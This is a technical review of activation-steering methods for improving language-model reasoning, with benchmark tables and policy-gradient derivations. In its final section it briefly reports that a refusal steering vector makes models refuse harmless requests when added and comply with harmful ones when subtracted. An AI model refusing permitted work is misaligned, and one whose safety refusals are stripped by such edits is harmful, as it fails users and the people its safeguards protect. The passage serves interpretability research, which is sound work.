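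| Model and benchmark | Direct answer | ITI | Fractional Reasoning | COMPASS | Chain-of-thought prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 66.8 | 73.8 | 79.9 | 83.7 | 83.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SVAMP | 81.0 | 68.7 | 81.0 | 85.7 | 85.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 42.4 | 23.6 | 42.2 | 45.2 | 47.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 76.2 | 71.9 | 88.3 | 89.8 | 92.3 |
| Gemma4-12B, GSM8K | 49.4 | 22.3 | 65.4 | 88.0 | 96.1 |
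| Gemma4-12B, SVAMP | 74.7 | 64.0 | 85.6 | 79.3 | 94.3 |

The abstract reports an average gain of 16 points on GSM8K, though the gains in the results table average 23.

These gains were measured with prompts that discourage reasoning. The Qwen3-4B prompt includes "Do not show any working or explanation", and the other models' prompts ask for the answer directly or for only the final answer. COMPASS largely counteracts these instructions. When asked how much milk Mary gets if half of her 30 sheep give 1 kg each and the other half give 2 kg each, the unsteered Llama model answered 15 kg. The steered model began with "To", worked out 15 kg for one half and 30 kg for the other, and reached 45 kg.

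Anyone who controls the prompt can get the same effect by asking the model to show its working. The chain-of-thought prompt scored higher than COMPASS in four of the six rows, by as much as 15 points, and less than one point lower in the other two. COMPASS does give shorter responses. On SVAMP, Qwen3-4B averaged 68 tokens with COMPASS and 224 with the chain-of-thought prompt.

The same heads and strengths also helped on new benchmarks. Steering with those chosen on GSM8K raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on GSM-Plus, a set of altered GSM8K problems, from 65.6% to 80.4%, compared with 84.1% for chain-of-thought prompting. On HARP, a set of competition problems, steering raised the Llama model's accuracy only from 21.5% to 22.7%, compared with 27.1% for chain-of-thought prompting.

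### Controls for the heads and the direction

Dutta and colleagues varied the heads and the direction separately with the Llama model on MATH-500. The unsteered score in these tests was 40.8%, slightly below the figure in the main results:

| Heads | Direction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | | 40.8 |
| Selected by score | Correctness | 45.0 |
| Random, from the same layer | Correctness | 41.1 |
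| Selected by score | Random | 39.7 |

The pattern suggests that both choices matter, but the whole gain is only 21 of 500 problems. Other tests gave larger effects. On GSM8K, the Llama model's accuracy was 65.0% unsteered, 82.9% with the normal direction, and 46.8% with the direction reversed. Using one head instead of eight still gave 75.1%, more than half of the gain.

ITI, the comparison method, chooses heads by how well they predict correctness. Steering the heads it chose lowered the Llama model's MATH-500 accuracy to 23.6%, so a head that carries information about correctness isn't necessarily a good place to steer. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ITI, though. Dutta and colleagues tried only strengths of 8 to 32 standard deviations, which may suit heads in the last layers better than the heads ITI picked from the whole network, and weaker steering might have done less damage.

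*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) supports the simplified head score in a different setting, where a model must follow the right one of several conflicting instructions. Heads chosen by their direct effect on the logits steered far better than random heads. Choosing heads by the full gradient, which includes effects through later layers, worked about equally well.

None of these controls shows that the direction represents correctness. The results fit a simpler explanation, in which steering makes the model more likely to begin with "To", and responses that begin this way usually include working. Reversing the direction would then push the model towards answering without working. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) makes this explanation more plausible. They trained a steering vector for the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and it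 mainly raised the probability of "To" as the first token. Adding "To" to the end of the prompt, without steering, gave about three quarters of the same gain. Dutta and colleagues could test this on COMPASS by adding "To" to their direct-answer prompts, but they don't report doing so.

### When the COMPASS target is a policy gradient

COMPASS scores heads against the target direction $u = W_U^\top(p_+ - p_-)$, which looks much like a policy gradient for the first token. In *Policy Gradient Steering*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) write the policy gradient at an activation $h$ as the average of $(G - b)\,\nabla_h \log \pi(a \mid o)$, where $G$ is the outcome that follows action $a$ in situation $o$, and $b$ is the average reward. Here $a$ is the first token, $o$ is the question, and $G$ is 1 or 0.

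Let $P_q$ be the distribution the model predicts for the first token of question $q$. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the logits is 1 minus its own probability for that token, and minus the probability for every other token. Ignoring the final normalisation, and with $c$ as the share of correct responses, the policy gradient at the end of the network is

$$c(1-c)\,W_U^\top\Big[(p_+ - p_-) - (\bar P_+ - \bar P_-)\Big]$$

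where $\bar P_+$ is the average of $P_q$ over the questions answered correctly and $\bar P_-$ the average over the rest. If the two averages are equal, the last bracket vanishes and the policy gradient is $c(1-c)\,u$. The two directions then coincide exactly. COMPASS balances correct and wrong responses on GSM8K and MATH, so the factor is 1/4.

When the averages differ, the two directions can disagree completely. Consider two imaginary models that begin every response with either "To" or a dollar sign:

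| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | All alike | Half easy, half hard |
| Probability of "To" | 0.5 on every question | 0.9 on easy ones, 0.3 on hard ones |
| Success | 80% after "To", 20% otherwise | Always on easy ones, never on hard ones |
| "To" among correct responses | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| "To" among wrong responses | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Entry for "To" in $p_+ - p_-$ | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Policy gradient for the logit of "To" | 0.15 | 0 |

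COMPASS would have the same target for both models, although raising the probability of "To" improves the answers only in model A. In model B, "To" is merely more common on questions the model would have solved anyway. Steering the real models towards "To" did raise accuracy, so they can't be purely like B, but part of the target may still reflect which questions are easy.

Sampling several responses to each question would remove this problem. Correct and wrong responses to the same question come from the same predicted distribution, so comparing them within questions makes the two averages equal. Dutta and colleagues instead generate one response per question by always choosing the most probable token, so strictly speaking there is no sampling for a policy gradient to describe.

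Resampling wouldn't fix the per-head directions, however, because COMPASS records activations at the end of the prompt, before the first token, and every response to a question shares those activations. Poupart and colleagues make the same objection to contrast vectors in general, since two rollouts that diverge from the same state have identical activations at the decision, and subtracting them gives zero. A COMPASS head direction can therefore only describe how solved questions differ from unsolved ones. The score then selects the heads where that difference happens to promote a good first token.

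### Correctness directions in a model that always shows its working

If COMPASS mostly restores written reasoning that the prompt had suppressed, a similar correctness direction should help much less in a model that already writes out its reasoning. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) tested such a model in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*. They trained a small transformer with 3 million weights on a puzzle that involves combining six numbers to reach a target. The model writes out its whole search, including a special marker whenever it backtracks to an earlier state.

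Linear probes could predict from the model's activations whether its final answer would be right. Near the end of the response, a probe ranked a random successful response above a random failed one about 94% of the time. Nwadike and colleagues steered with three kinds of vector: probe weights, differences of means, and vectors optimised to make correct answers more likely. In the attention-head tests, the best results corrected the answers to 5 of 256 problems but made 3 or 4 others wrong. Steering all 22 heads with probe weights corrected 3 and made 7 wrong. Heads chosen by how well they separated correct from wrong responses did not consistently do better than random heads.

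The experiment tests COMPASS only indirectly, because Nwadike and colleagues didn't select heads by their effect on the logits, and a model this small may work differently. Its result is still consistent with the idea that a correctness vector helps when it triggers a useful behavior the model has but isn't using. A direct test would run COMPASS with a chain-of-thought prompt and check whether accuracy still rises.

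### GrAInS: attribution over the words of the prompt

GrAInS uses integrated gradients to choose which input tokens to build a steering vector from. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *GrAInS*, designed it for text models and for models that also take images, and presented it at the ACL conference in 2026. It needs pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one not, such as a true and a false answer. The method works as follows:

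1. Define the output as $f(x) = \log P(y_{\text{pos}} \mid x) - \log P(y_{\text{neg}} \mid x)$, the model's preference for the good response over the bad one.
2. Compute integrated gradients for every token of the prompt, starting from neutral token vectors, and add up the coordinates to get one score per token.
3. Mask the three tokens with the highest positive scores and record how the residual stream at the last token changes in each layer. Do the same for the three most negative tokens.
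4. Repeat for 50 examples. For each layer, find the main direction of the changes for the positive tokens and the main direction for the negative ones (the first principal components), then subtract the second from the first.
5. During generation, add the result at every layer and every token, and rescale each activation to its original length.

Nguyen and colleagues don't use attribution to choose where to inject the vector. They found that steering all layers did about as well as steering the best single layer (59.9% against 59.0% on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, with Qwen2.5-7B), and it avoids the search for that layer.

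The choice of tokens mattered. On TruthfulQA, an 8B Llama model scored 34.2% without steering and 38.5% with a vector built from random tokens. Choosing the tokens by plain gradient gave 41.7%, by SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) 45.1%, and by integrated gradients 47.4%. This is one of the clearer cases in which integration improves on a single gradient for steering. The integration used only five steps, fewer than the 20 to 300 that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend, so the attribution scores may be rough even though the vectors work.

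GrAInS also improved toxic text detection and faithfulness to a given context in two text models. In the image model LLaVA-1.6-7B, it lowered the hallucination rate from 0.62 to 0.51. It wasn't the best method in every comparison; for example, ordinary fine-tuning did slightly better on context faithfulness with Qwen2.5-7B.

None of these results is an improvement in reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues use their "general reasoning" category to check for side effects, mainly with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects. GrAInS barely changed the scores, which went from 69.3% to 69.2% for Llama and from 74.6% to 74.3% for Qwen. A standard difference-of-means method cut Llama's score to 51.5%.

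The method could be applied to reasoning with a correct rollout as the preferred response and a wrong one as the other. For a group of two rollouts, GRPO's advantages are +1 and −1, so $f$ would be twice the quantity that integrated policy gradient differentiates when its rollouts are frozen. The scores would apply to the words of the question instead of the model's components. They would share the weakness of frozen rollouts, because $f$ compares the probabilities the model assigns to two existing texts and doesn't measure how often the model would succeed.

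## Using a policy gradient as the steering vector

Integrated policy gradient uses policy gradients to rank components, then scales the top few per cent. Policy Gradient Steering, which Poupart and colleagues propose, skips the ranking and adds the whole gradient to the activation. For a small enough step, this raises the average outcome by construction.

### Building the vector

The method starts from a trained model and a new goal, expressed as a reward. The model can be anything that chooses actions. For a language model, an action would be a token and the situation would be the text so far. The method works as follows:

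1. Collect some rollouts and give each action $a_t$ a return $G_t$, the reward that follows it.
2. Subtract the reward average $b$ to get the advantage, $A_t = G_t - b$.
3. Choose one place in the network, with activation $h$. For every action, compute the gradient of its log-probability with respect to $h$, multiply it by the advantage, and average the results:

$$v = \mathbb{E}\big[A_t\,\rho_t\,\nabla_h \log \pi(a_t \mid o_t)\big]$$

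4. When the model runs, replace $h$ with $h + \alpha v$ in every situation.

Here $o_t$ is the situation, and $\rho_t$ is 1 if the rollouts came from the model being steered. If they came from a different model, $\rho_t$ is the steered model's probability for the action divided by the other model's. Poupart and colleagues warn that this correction is incomplete, because the other model also encounters different situations.

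The length of $v$ depends on the scale of the reward, so it is no guide to how strongly to steer. Poupart and colleagues set $\alpha$ from a budget $\varepsilon$ for how far the action probabilities may move, measured as a KL divergence. For small shifts, the divergence grows with the square of the strength:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2\, v^\top F v, \qquad \alpha = \sqrt{\frac{2\varepsilon}{v^\top F v}}$$

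$F$ is the Fisher information matrix, the average of $\nabla_h \log \pi(a \mid o)\,\nabla_h \log \pi(a \mid o)^\top$ over situations and actions. A direction that strongly affects the action probabilities has a large $v^\top F v$, so it gets a small $\alpha$.

The approximation is accurate only when the probabilities change little. Suppose steering changes the logit of a single token. If the token has probability 0.5 and the budget is 0.1, the formula raises the logit by 0.89 and the probability to 0.71. The true divergence is 0.097, close to the budget. If the token starts at probability 0.01, the formula raises the logit by 4.5 and the probability to 0.47, and the true divergence is 0.59, almost six times the budget.

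Long responses add another problem, because the divergence accumulates from token to token. At 0.1 per token, it reaches 50 over a 500-token response, so the unsteered model gives a typical steered response a log-probability about 50 lower than the steered model does. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, analyse this for vectors added just before the model computes its logits. Steering a token changes its own distribution and also the text that later tokens continue. A Fisher penalty covers only the first change. They prove that the second is negligible for very weak steering, but their bound on the error grows with the length of the response.

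### Why a contrast vector can miss the decision

Poupart and colleagues object to contrast vectors because two rollouts have identical activations at the point where they diverge, so the contrast there is zero. The policy gradient is nonzero at that point because the two actions have different log-probability gradients.

The argument carries over exactly to two responses to one prompt. A transformer's activation at a position depends only on the text up to that position, so two responses have identical activations until they first differ. Suppose both contain "8 × 3 =", and the model continues with "24" 70% of the time, which leads to success, and with "25" otherwise, which leads to failure. The activation at the equals sign is the same in both. If $u_{24}$ and $u_{25}$ are the directions that raise the two logits most steeply, the policy gradient through this one token is

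$$0.7 \times 0.3 \times (u_{24} - u_{25}) = 0.21\,(u_{24} - u_{25})$$

which favours the right answer.

In practice, researchers average activations over many tokens, and the texts differ after the split, so the contrast isn't zero. But Poupart and colleagues point out that it reflects the consequences of the choice rather than its cause. Averaging can also stop the shared text from cancelling. If two responses share their first 50 tokens, and one is 100 tokens long and the other 500, the shared part makes up half of one average and a tenth of the other. If $s$ is the average activation over the shared part, the difference between the two averages contains $0.4s$ only because the lengths differ.

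A contrast vector can still steer well, even though it contains no credit for the choice at the shared state. Backtracking vectors compare moments when the model is about to backtrack with moments in other texts when it isn't, so the activations differ. A vector that only describes the consequences of a choice may also be enough to steer a language model, because text that looks like careful working tends to continue that way.

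### Results in a gridworld, chess and football

Poupart and colleagues tested the argument on a small grid where two routes lead from the start to the goal. They trained a simple network only to reach the goal, then steered it towards one route. The table gives the probability of taking the desired route, with the standard deviation over five repetitions of the fitting:

| Method | Upper route, from 20 rollouts | Upper route, from one rollout per route | Lower route, from 20 rollouts |
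|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.43 ± 0.06 | 0.43 ± 0.06 | 0.57 ± 0.06 |
| Random direction | 0.45 ± 0.06 | 0.45 ± 0.06 | 0.57 ± 0.08 |
| Difference of means | 0.41 ± 0.07 | 0.40 ± 0.07 | 0.52 ± 0.08 |
| Policy Gradient Steering | 0.82 ± 0.07 | 0.82 ± 0.07 | 0.83 ± 0.07 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 0.86 ± 0.13 | 0.78 ± 0.15 | 0.92 ± 0.05 |

Two more elaborate methods that compare activations from the two routes reached only 0.45 and 0.49 for the upper route. Policy Gradient Steering scored 0.81 even when it acted only on the single layer the contrast methods used, so its use of two layers in the comparison doesn't explain the gap.

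The vector also affects the network where steering isn't wanted. In the upper right corner the network has to move down towards the goal, and steering towards the upper route lowered the probability of that move from 0.93 to 0.75.

The chess experiment used Maia-1500, a network that predicts the moves of human players of a given strength. Poupart and colleagues fitted a separate vector for each of three tactics (forks, pins and skewers), using 40 puzzles per vector. Individually, the vectors raised the log-probability of the correct move on new puzzles by an average of 0.403 ± 0.005, about a 1.5-fold increase in probability. Fine-tuning at the same budget raised it by 0.382 ± 0.012. With all three vectors active, the gain was 0.804 ± 0.014, compared with 0.807 ± 0.020 for fine-tuning. On two other Maia networks, the policy gradient did not consistently outperform the other methods.

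The three vectors probably overlap a good deal. If the quadratic approximation held, three unrelated vectors with a budget of 0.1 each would move the probabilities by 0.3 in total, and three identical ones by 0.9. The measured total was 0.69. Each puzzle is a single decision with a known answer, so the experiment doesn't test whether the method can assign credit over a long sequence.

The football results are the least consistent. A passing vector raised one team's completed passes per simulated match from 6.0 ± 4.6 to 29.8 ± 16.0, while a random vector left the number at 5.6 ± 6.6. But in another experiment, Poupart and colleagues fitted a passing vector to each of four teams from its own matches, and one team's completed passes fell from 70.2 ± 14.8 to 28.2 ± 14.3. Vectors for shooting lowered the average number of shots for three of the four teams, though the spread was large.

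None of these experiments used a language model. Poupart and colleagues also say that a behavioural effect doesn't by itself establish a mechanistic interpretation of the vector. The gradient points towards a better outcome whether or not its direction corresponds to anything the network represents.

### LatentSeek: a separate update for each problem

LatentSeek, which Li, Li and colleagues (2025) introduce in *Seek in the Dark*, applies policy gradients to language models, but fits a new intervention for every problem. The model first writes an ordinary response. The program keeps the final-layer activations for the first part of it, for example the first 20% of tokens, and the model grades its own answer on a scale from −1 to 0. If the grade is too low, the program updates each stored activation $z_t$ with

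$$z_t \leftarrow z_t + \eta\, R\, \nabla_{z_t} \log \pi(x_t \mid z_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the token at that position, $R$ the grade and $\eta$ the step size. It turns the new activations into tokens, lets the model continue from there, and repeats until the grade is high enough or the program reaches a limit, typically ten rounds.

The main experiments use greedy decoding, so each round has only one response and no average to compare it with. Since $R$ is never positive, the update can only make the current tokens less likely. The update works more like a guided retry than an estimate of which activations lead to success. No later layer uses the edited activations, so they affect the rest of the response only through the tokens the model writes.

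The table shows average accuracy over five models. Best-of-N samples several responses and keeps the best one. The two prompts specify different answer formats, one a box and the other JSON.

| Test set and answer format | Chain-of-thought prompt | Best-of-N | LatentSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, boxed | 73.4 | 80.5 | 83.3 |
| GSM8K, JSON | 61.6 | 62.0 | 77.2 |
| MATH-500, boxed | 60.8 | 61.2 | 64.6 |
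| MATH-500, JSON | 45.8 | 47.1 | 51.0 |

LatentSeek's 15-point gain over best-of-N on GSM8K, which the paper highlights, was measured with the JSON prompt. With the boxed prompt, the gain is under 3 points. For the Llama model, putting a few worked examples in the prompt gave 83.4% on GSM8K, close to LatentSeek's 83.7%, but only 42.5% on MATH-500, compared with LatentSeek's 54.6%.

Li, Li and colleagues ran two controls. Adding random noise once to the stored activations left GSM8K accuracy slightly below that of the chain-of-thought prompt, so arbitrary changes don't help. Replacing the grade with a constant −1 cut accuracy with the JSON prompt from 77.2% to 63.0%. They conclude that the grade is essential to the optimisation. But the grade also decides when to stop, so with a constant −1 the program keeps pushing the model away from answers that are already right. The control therefore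 can't separate the benefit of a better direction from the benefit of better stopping.

A further experiment used the answer key as the grade, 0 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. GSM8K accuracy rose to 90.2%, but this measures how often the search finds the right answer when it can check against the key, which a user with an unsolved problem doesn't have.

The steered text is sometimes garbled. One response begins "Let find this, let'll more understand it" but still reaches the right answer. Li, Li and colleagues conclude that the best reasoning for a model needn't look like human reasoning. A more ordinary explanation is that the program edits only the opening, and the model then solves the problem in the unedited text that follows.

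Entesari and colleagues' method, MISVO, is closer to a true policy gradient. It also fits vectors for one prompt, but in each round it samples several responses from the steered model, compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others, and penalises changes to the token probabilities. It found higher-reward responses than competing methods in six of seven combinations of model and task, with tasks covering human preferences and code.

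### Vectors trained by reinforcement learning

A vector that works on every problem takes more training. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, added one vector to the residual stream after each layer, started them all at zero, and trained only those vectors by reinforcement learning. On a model with 8 billion weights, the published version of the paper gives the number of trained values as about 0.0016% of the total. The table compares this with training all the weights, for models trained and tested on the same kind of problem:

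| Problems | Model | Untrained | Vectors only | All weights | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6 | 73.8 | 78.9 | 94% |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3 | 79.9 | 86.5 | 88% |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 | 70.4 | 76.5 | 92% |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 100% |
| MATH | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 | 51.4 | 44.5 | 116% |
| MATH | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.7 | 65.3 | 70.4 | 88% |
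| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8 | 22.1 | 27.4 | 80% |
| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32.5 | 50.8 | 52.4 | 92% |

Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues take this as evidence that reinforcement learning amplifies skills the model already has. The scores near zero support a narrower conclusion, because a response counts as correct only if it has the right answer in a box. The vectors probably work partly by getting the model to finish in the required format.

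*Small Vectors, Big Effects*, the follow-up study, used harder benchmarks. With steering vectors at every layer, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 42.9% over six benchmarks, against 43.8% with full training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 25.8% with the vectors and 26.4% with full training. The trained models sampled their answers at full randomness. The untrained models scored 14.3% (Qwen) and 11.7% (Llama) when sampled the same way, and 24.8% and 21.5% with greedy decoding. For Llama, switching the untrained model to greedy decoding gives two thirds of the gain from full training.

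The vectors don't show where in the model reasoning happens. When the same study trained a single vector at one layer of the Qwen model, most choices of layer gave results between 35% and 40%. By the time the effect of an early vector reached a later layer, it was nearly at right angles to the vector that training finds for that layer. Transfer between related models was uneven. Vectors from the base Llama model gave its instruction-following version 74% of the gain it got from its own vectors, but vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct worse.

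Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, reached a similar result with a different method. They first trained a model fully by reinforcement learning, then trained fixed vectors to make the original model imitate it. On most tasks in maths, science, code and instruction-following, the vectors recovered over 85% of the gain from reinforcement learning. The vectors worked poorly near the output layers. Letting their strength vary from token to token helped there, which suggests that the right correction depends on the text.

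Cai and colleagues also found that several different vectors had similar effects. On science questions with the distilled 1.5B Qwen model, their first set of vectors reached 67.5% accuracy, and an eighth set, orthogonal to the previous seven at every layer, reached 62.0%. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* had found that vectors orthogonal to the original did not match its performance, but it tested only two, each at a single layer. If many directions work, finding one of them is weak evidence about how the model reasons.

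Fitting a vector to imitate a trained model may also understate what a fixed vector can do. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) found that, in an image-generating model, vectors trained directly on the reward produced a larger gain than full reinforcement learning, while vectors fitted to imitate the fully trained model produced a smaller one.

### Steering rollouts during training

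Zeng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Exploration for Visual and Textual Reasoning with RLVR*, steer a model during training to make its rollouts more varied. With GRPO, the model learns nothing from a problem when all eight rollouts are right or all are wrong. Their method takes the difference in average activation between correct and incorrect responses to the same problem, sorts many such differences into three clusters, and turns each cluster into a vector. Two rollouts run unsteered and two run with each vector. Training then updates the model's ordinary weights, and the finished model runs without steering.

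Accuracy across six maths benchmarks rose by 4.87 points over plain GRPO for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and by 1.87 points for Qwen3-8B-Base. The steering vectors are the averaged contrast vectors that Poupart and colleagues criticise, but here they don't need to point towards correct answers, because GRPO can reward any useful new attempt they lead to. The steered and unsteered models give the sampled tokens different probabilities, so the training weights each token by the ratio of the two and caps the weight. Like $\rho_t$ in Policy Gradient Steering, the ratio corrects for the effect of steering on the choice of each token, but not for its effect on the text before that token.

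### One gradient step or many

Policy Gradient Steering uses one gradient from one batch, whereas reinforcement learning repeats the update many times. Poupart and colleagues also tested repeated updates. In the gridworld, the probability of the upper route stayed at 0.86 for one to five updates and was 0.85 after ten. In chess, going from one update to ten lowered the average gain of a single vector from 0.403 to 0.380, but raised the gain of the three vectors combined from 0.805 to 0.852.

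Those updates all reused the same data. Reinforcement learning instead samples new rollouts from the steered model for each update, and *Small Vectors, Big Effects* used 2,048 per update. New rollouts matter when steering makes the model write texts it rarely wrote before. Suppose that 2% of responses begin by setting out the steps, and that these are the ones worth improving. A batch of 1,000 rollouts from the unsteered model contains about 20 of them, so the first gradient can show that the opening helps but contains little information about what should follow it. Once steering has raised the share to 90%, the next batch contains about 900.

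The gridworld hardly tests this, because a single choice at the start largely determines the route. The high scores of vectors trained on maths problems are therefore evidence that repeated optimisation works, but they don't show that a single policy gradient would do as well. Because those vectors start at zero, the first gradient in their training is a Policy Gradient Steering vector, up to the scale of the reward. An experimenter could save that gradient, set its strength from a KL budget, and compare its accuracy with the finished vector's.

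## How reliably attribution-guided steering controls reasoning

Suppose an engineer finds a vector that makes a model check its work more often. Before relying on it, the engineer would want to know that doubling its strength roughly doubles the checking, that subtracting it reduces the checking, and that steering with it causes no new mistakes on questions the model already answered correctly.

### Tests of control

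A method passes the sign test if steering in the opposite direction has the opposite effect. The attention heads that Park and colleagues scaled fail this test, because accuracy on MATH-500 rose whether they turned the heads up or down. Steering the components a method selects should also work better than steering randomly chosen ones. When Li and colleagues amplified randomly chosen coordinates in Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on GPQA rose from 23.2% to 27.8%, slightly above the 27.3% they got with coordinates selected by integrated policy gradient.

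An average gain can also hide harm to individual prompts. Integrated policy gradient's gain of 2.8 points on MATH-500 amounts to 14 more correct answers. Steering may have corrected 14 answers and spoiled none, or corrected 60 and made 46 correct ones wrong. In the second case, 43% of the changes in correctness were for the worse, and the net gain is only 1.4 times the typical size of a difference due to chance.

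The table sets five methods against eight tests. A dash marks a test with no known result.

| Test | Integrated policy gradient | Backtracking vectors | COMPASS | GrAInS | Policy Gradient Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect grows smoothly with strength | Yes, in two 1.5B models | — | — | — | — |
| Effect reverses with sign | Amplifying raised MATH-500 accuracy from 63.0% by about 3 points; ablating cut it to 28.8% | Yes | GSM8K: 65.0 to 82.9, or 46.8 reversed | — | — |
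| Beats random choices | In 7 of 8 comparisons | Beats random noise | 45.0 against 41.1 | 47.4 against 38.5 | 0.82 against 0.45 |
| Spares other abilities | Ablating lowered the AlpacaEval score only from 12.1 to 10.8 | — | — | MMLU: 69.3 to 69.2 | Cut a necessary move from 0.93 to 0.75 |
| Holds on new tasks | Amplifying coordinates chosen on maths raised a coding score from 11.6 to 21.3 | Yes, on 50 similar tasks | Large gain on GSM-Plus, small on HARP | — | New puzzles yes, other chess networks mixed |
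| Holds when responses are sampled | Share of AIME problems solved at least once in 8 tries rose from 25.1% to 32.6% | — | — | — | — |
| Helps most individual prompts | — | — | — | — | — |
| Beats prompting or fine-tuning | — | — | Usually below a chain-of-thought prompt | Mixed | About level with fine-tuning |

Integrated policy gradient has results for the most tests, but its sign test compares changes of unequal size, because zeroing a component is a much larger change than multiplying it by 1.1. No method has results for individual prompts. Li and colleagues could report these without new experiments, because they use greedy decoding and already have a steered and an unsteered answer to every problem.

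### Variation from prompt to prompt

Tan and colleagues showed in 2024 that the effect of adding a steering vector to a language model's activations varies with the individual prompt. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) measured this variation in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. They built vectors from seven kinds of training prompt, using 250 examples for each dataset, and tested each vector on 500 more. For each test sample, they compared the logit of the wanted answer with the logit of the unwanted one. Vectors from every kind of prompt raised this difference on average, but it fell for between 29% and 43% of individual samples.

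A follow-up, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), found that the share of samples that moved the wrong way ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. Even among the six datasets where steering worked best, the share was between 9.5% and 22.5%.

Braun and colleagues also found that steering worked better when the activation differences of the individual training pairs pointed in similar directions. Researchers can check this before steering to help predict how well it will work.

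The same check would suit integrated policy gradient, which averages each component's score over questions. A component that scores 10 on one question and −0.5 on nine others averages 0.55, even though it counts against the better answers on nine of the ten. Reporting the share of questions with a positive score would reveal this. The two studies measured a change in logits at one point in the text, so their failure rates may not hold for long chains of reasoning.

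### Side effects, and the comparison with prompting

In the broadest recent comparison, *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma 2 models. Each method was meant to make responses express a given concept, and a language model graded how well they did so from 0 to 2. The researchers also measured side effects on fluency, relevance to the question, knowledge, maths, bias and safety, and combined eleven of these measures into one score.

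No activation steering method made the model express the concept more strongly than a prompt did without also causing more side effects. The table shows some of the results for the 2-billion-parameter model. The first three columns of numbers are changes on the 0-to-2 scale for English prompts, and the last shows how much of the overall improvement remained when the prompts were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish.

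| Method | Gain in the concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Improvement kept in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 92% |
| A-PSR, a learned vector whose strength varies by token | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| FLAS, an auxiliary network that moves activations towards a described concept | 1.06 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 43% |
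| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

Difference of means, the method behind most reasoning vectors, gave the smallest gain and the greatest loss of fluency in Yang and colleagues' experiments. They asked models to bring a subject into unrelated responses, which makes the responses less relevant. The method may do better on reasoning, because a model steered to reason better still has to answer the question.

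Weak steering sometimes improved measures it wasn't aimed at, and reversing the direction removed or reversed those gains. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the concepts are entangled, so steering one changes others. This complicates claims about reasoning too, because a vector may raise maths scores by changing some unrelated behaviour.

### Whether good localisation predicts good control

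Attribution-guided steering assumes that the components most responsible for a behaviour are the best ones to change. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) tested this assumption for stored facts and found that it fails. The paper compared causal tracing, which locates facts, with methods that change facts by rewriting the weights of a single layer. Causal tracing damages a model's input, then restores activations one place at a time to see which ones bring back the right answer. The layers it picked out were no better to edit than others. A model may read a fact out at one layer, while an edit at another layer overrides it.

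*Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) tries to forecast which interventions on stored facts will change the target without changing much else. Measures of where a fact is located added little to the forecast. The best predictor was the measured response to the same intervention at low strength. The results held in three models, with scores of 0.80 to 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect forecast.

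Testing a small steering dose takes more computation for reasoning than for factual recall, because accuracy has to be estimated from many rollouts. If the dose raises accuracy from 63% to 64%, detecting the change at two standard errors takes about 19,000 rollouts with the dose and as many without. At 550 tokens per rollout and 5,000 tokens per second, testing one candidate takes a little over an hour, so a researcher would still need attribution to draw up a shortlist.

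Localised changes to the weights also give mixed results. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) used the moments when people stepped in to correct AI agents as training data, and compared ordinary fine-tuning with fine-tuning limited to the layers where interventions had the largest causal effect. The localised version won outright only on a Qwen model, where it cut the need for human intervention by 84% to 86% in three repetitions and left general ability unchanged on a 50-item test. It failed on Gemma, Nemo, OLMo-3 and Phi-4, for reasons that differed between models. The researchers had also written down two predictions about how their findings on the first models would carry over to new families, including one about the depth of the most important layers, and both were wrong.

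Attribution has also had successes. The layer it picked for the backtracking vector was close to the best one in a direct test, and COMPASS's heads beat random heads from the same layer. In both cases, the score measured the planned intervention's effect on the output, whereas the failures with facts came from scores that measured where the model holds or uses information.

### How an added vector acts

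*What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) used attribution to trace how a steering vector affects a model. It studied refusal in three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Adding the vector makes a model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model comply with harmful ones.

One study used EAP-IG to compare a steered and an unsteered run on the same text, instead of runs on two different prompts. At each response token where the two runs predicted different next tokens, it increased the steering vector from zero to full strength in ten steps, averaged the gradients, and scored every connection after the steering layer. About 10% of the connections recovered 85% of the steering effect, and the other 90% recovered almost none of it.

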